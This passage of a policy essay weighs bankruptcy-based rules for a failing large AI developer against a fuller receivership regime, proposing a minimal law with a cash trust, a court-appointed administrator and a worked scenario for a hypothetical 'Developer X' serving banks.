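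The law could also protect large developers from competition. Developer X can afford lawyers and a $240 million annual charge, while a developer with $2 billion of revenue might not be able to afford even a smaller version of the same duties. Customers might also prefer a designated company because they expected its service to survive. Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* reports that David Sacks has accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it wants rules that would hold back competitors. Whatever Anthropic's motives, high thresholds would only partly solve this problem. They spare small companies until those companies grow enough to compete, then impose all the costs at once. Duties that increased gradually with the number of essential customers would do less harm.

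Some critics also object that an order blocking a model restricts speech before anyone has shown that the model causes harm. That objection applies mainly to safety orders, because a receiver who sells an insolvent company's assets restricts no one's speech. Officials could still abuse the receivership power by taking over a developer they disliked.

The most practical objection is that chapter 11 bankruptcy may already be good enough. New Consensus argues that bankruptcy would shut down services, scatter customers' data and let a foreign adversary buy the weights. Much of this describes chapter 7, whereas chapter 11 lets a company keep operating.

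Courts have handled similar problems under Chapter 11. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, it held data on about 15 million customers. The court appointed an ombudsman to examine the privacy risks of a sale, and a nonprofit led by one of the company's founders bought the business for $305 million.

The record on foreign buyers is more mixed. A123 Systems, a battery maker that had received a large federal grant, went bankrupt in October 2012. A Chinese car-parts company bought most of it for about $257 million after the US committee that reviews foreign investments approved the deal. An American company bought the military contracts. The government had a chance to block the sale, which weakens the claim that bankruptcy lets anyone with enough money buy sensitive technology. But officials had to decide within weeks, and most agencies today would need much longer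 than that to understand a model's weights.

Congress has also adjusted bankruptcy law for particular industries without creating a separate system. Courts must consider the public interest when they reorganize a railroad, and they generally appoint someone to monitor patient care when a hospital goes bankrupt. Similar provisions for AI developers could protect model weights and give customers time to switch providers.

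The strongest reason to do more is that a bankruptcy court cannot supply the cash to keep a service running. This supports requiring a reserve, but not adopting all of Title II.

### Developer X under a minimal law

A minimal law could leave most of the work to chapter 11 and add what it lacks:

1. A company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research must report its debts, computing contracts and essential customers. The total includes every company it directly or indirectly controls.
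2. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and the regulator of an affected industry can jointly designate the company if its service could stop before essential customers were able to switch.
3. A designated company must keep a tested plan for moving those customers, along with enough cash in trust to serve them for six months.
4. If the company cannot pay the bills due in the next 30 days, the Treasury can ask a bankruptcy court to appoint an administrator. The company has a week to object, and the court reviews every finding. If a safety order caused the shortage, the court reviews that order first.
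5. The administrator keeps essential services running for up to six months, secures the weights and sells the business under chapter 11.
6. The trust pays first. The Treasury may then lend, and it recovers the loan from the sale before charging the customers who received the extended service.
7. Officials who want to stop a dangerous model must use a separate safety law.

Developer X clearly has to report. It spends $84 billion a year, of which $48 billion goes to serving existing customers, leaving $36 billion for training and everything else.

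Suppose Developer X's reports, together with answers from the banks, show that 12 of the 20 largest US banks use its model to check payments for fraud. Nine have no tested alternative, and the slowest would need four months to switch. The agencies could designate Developer X on these facts, because its service might stop within weeks without new funding. But they should first ask whether bank regulators could make the nine banks test another model. If that took a few months and worked, the agencies would have no reason to designate the company.

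Assume the banks are not ready in time. Developer X puts $8 billion into the trust, equal to 4 percent of its assets. Two years later, investors stop funding it, and it cannot make its $3.3 billion monthly payment to the data center owner. The Treasury goes to court. Developer X's lawyers can dispute the accounts or the designation, but they can no longer win by pointing out that only 5 percent of its revenue comes from finance.

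The administrator stops training and keeps the existing models running. With a third of its revenue gone, the company loses about $0.7 billion a month, or $2.7 billion over the four months the banks need. The rest of the trust covers suppliers who want payment in advance. No public money is needed unless costs rise sharply or the move takes much longer than planned.

The unsecured lenders bear most of that $2.7 billion, because they would otherwise have shared it. They lose about 5 cents for every dollar of the $50 billion Developer X owes them, unless keeping the customers raises the sale price by at least as much. Those who lent after the law took effect would have known about the trust and could have charged more interest. Earlier lenders would have a better claim for compensation, so the law should apply gradually as old loans come due.

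The data center owner's lenders would get no help, although they could still lose about $38 billion if new tenants paid much less rent. A law written to keep fraud checks running would leave the regulators of the banks and funds that made the loans to deal with the largest financial loss.
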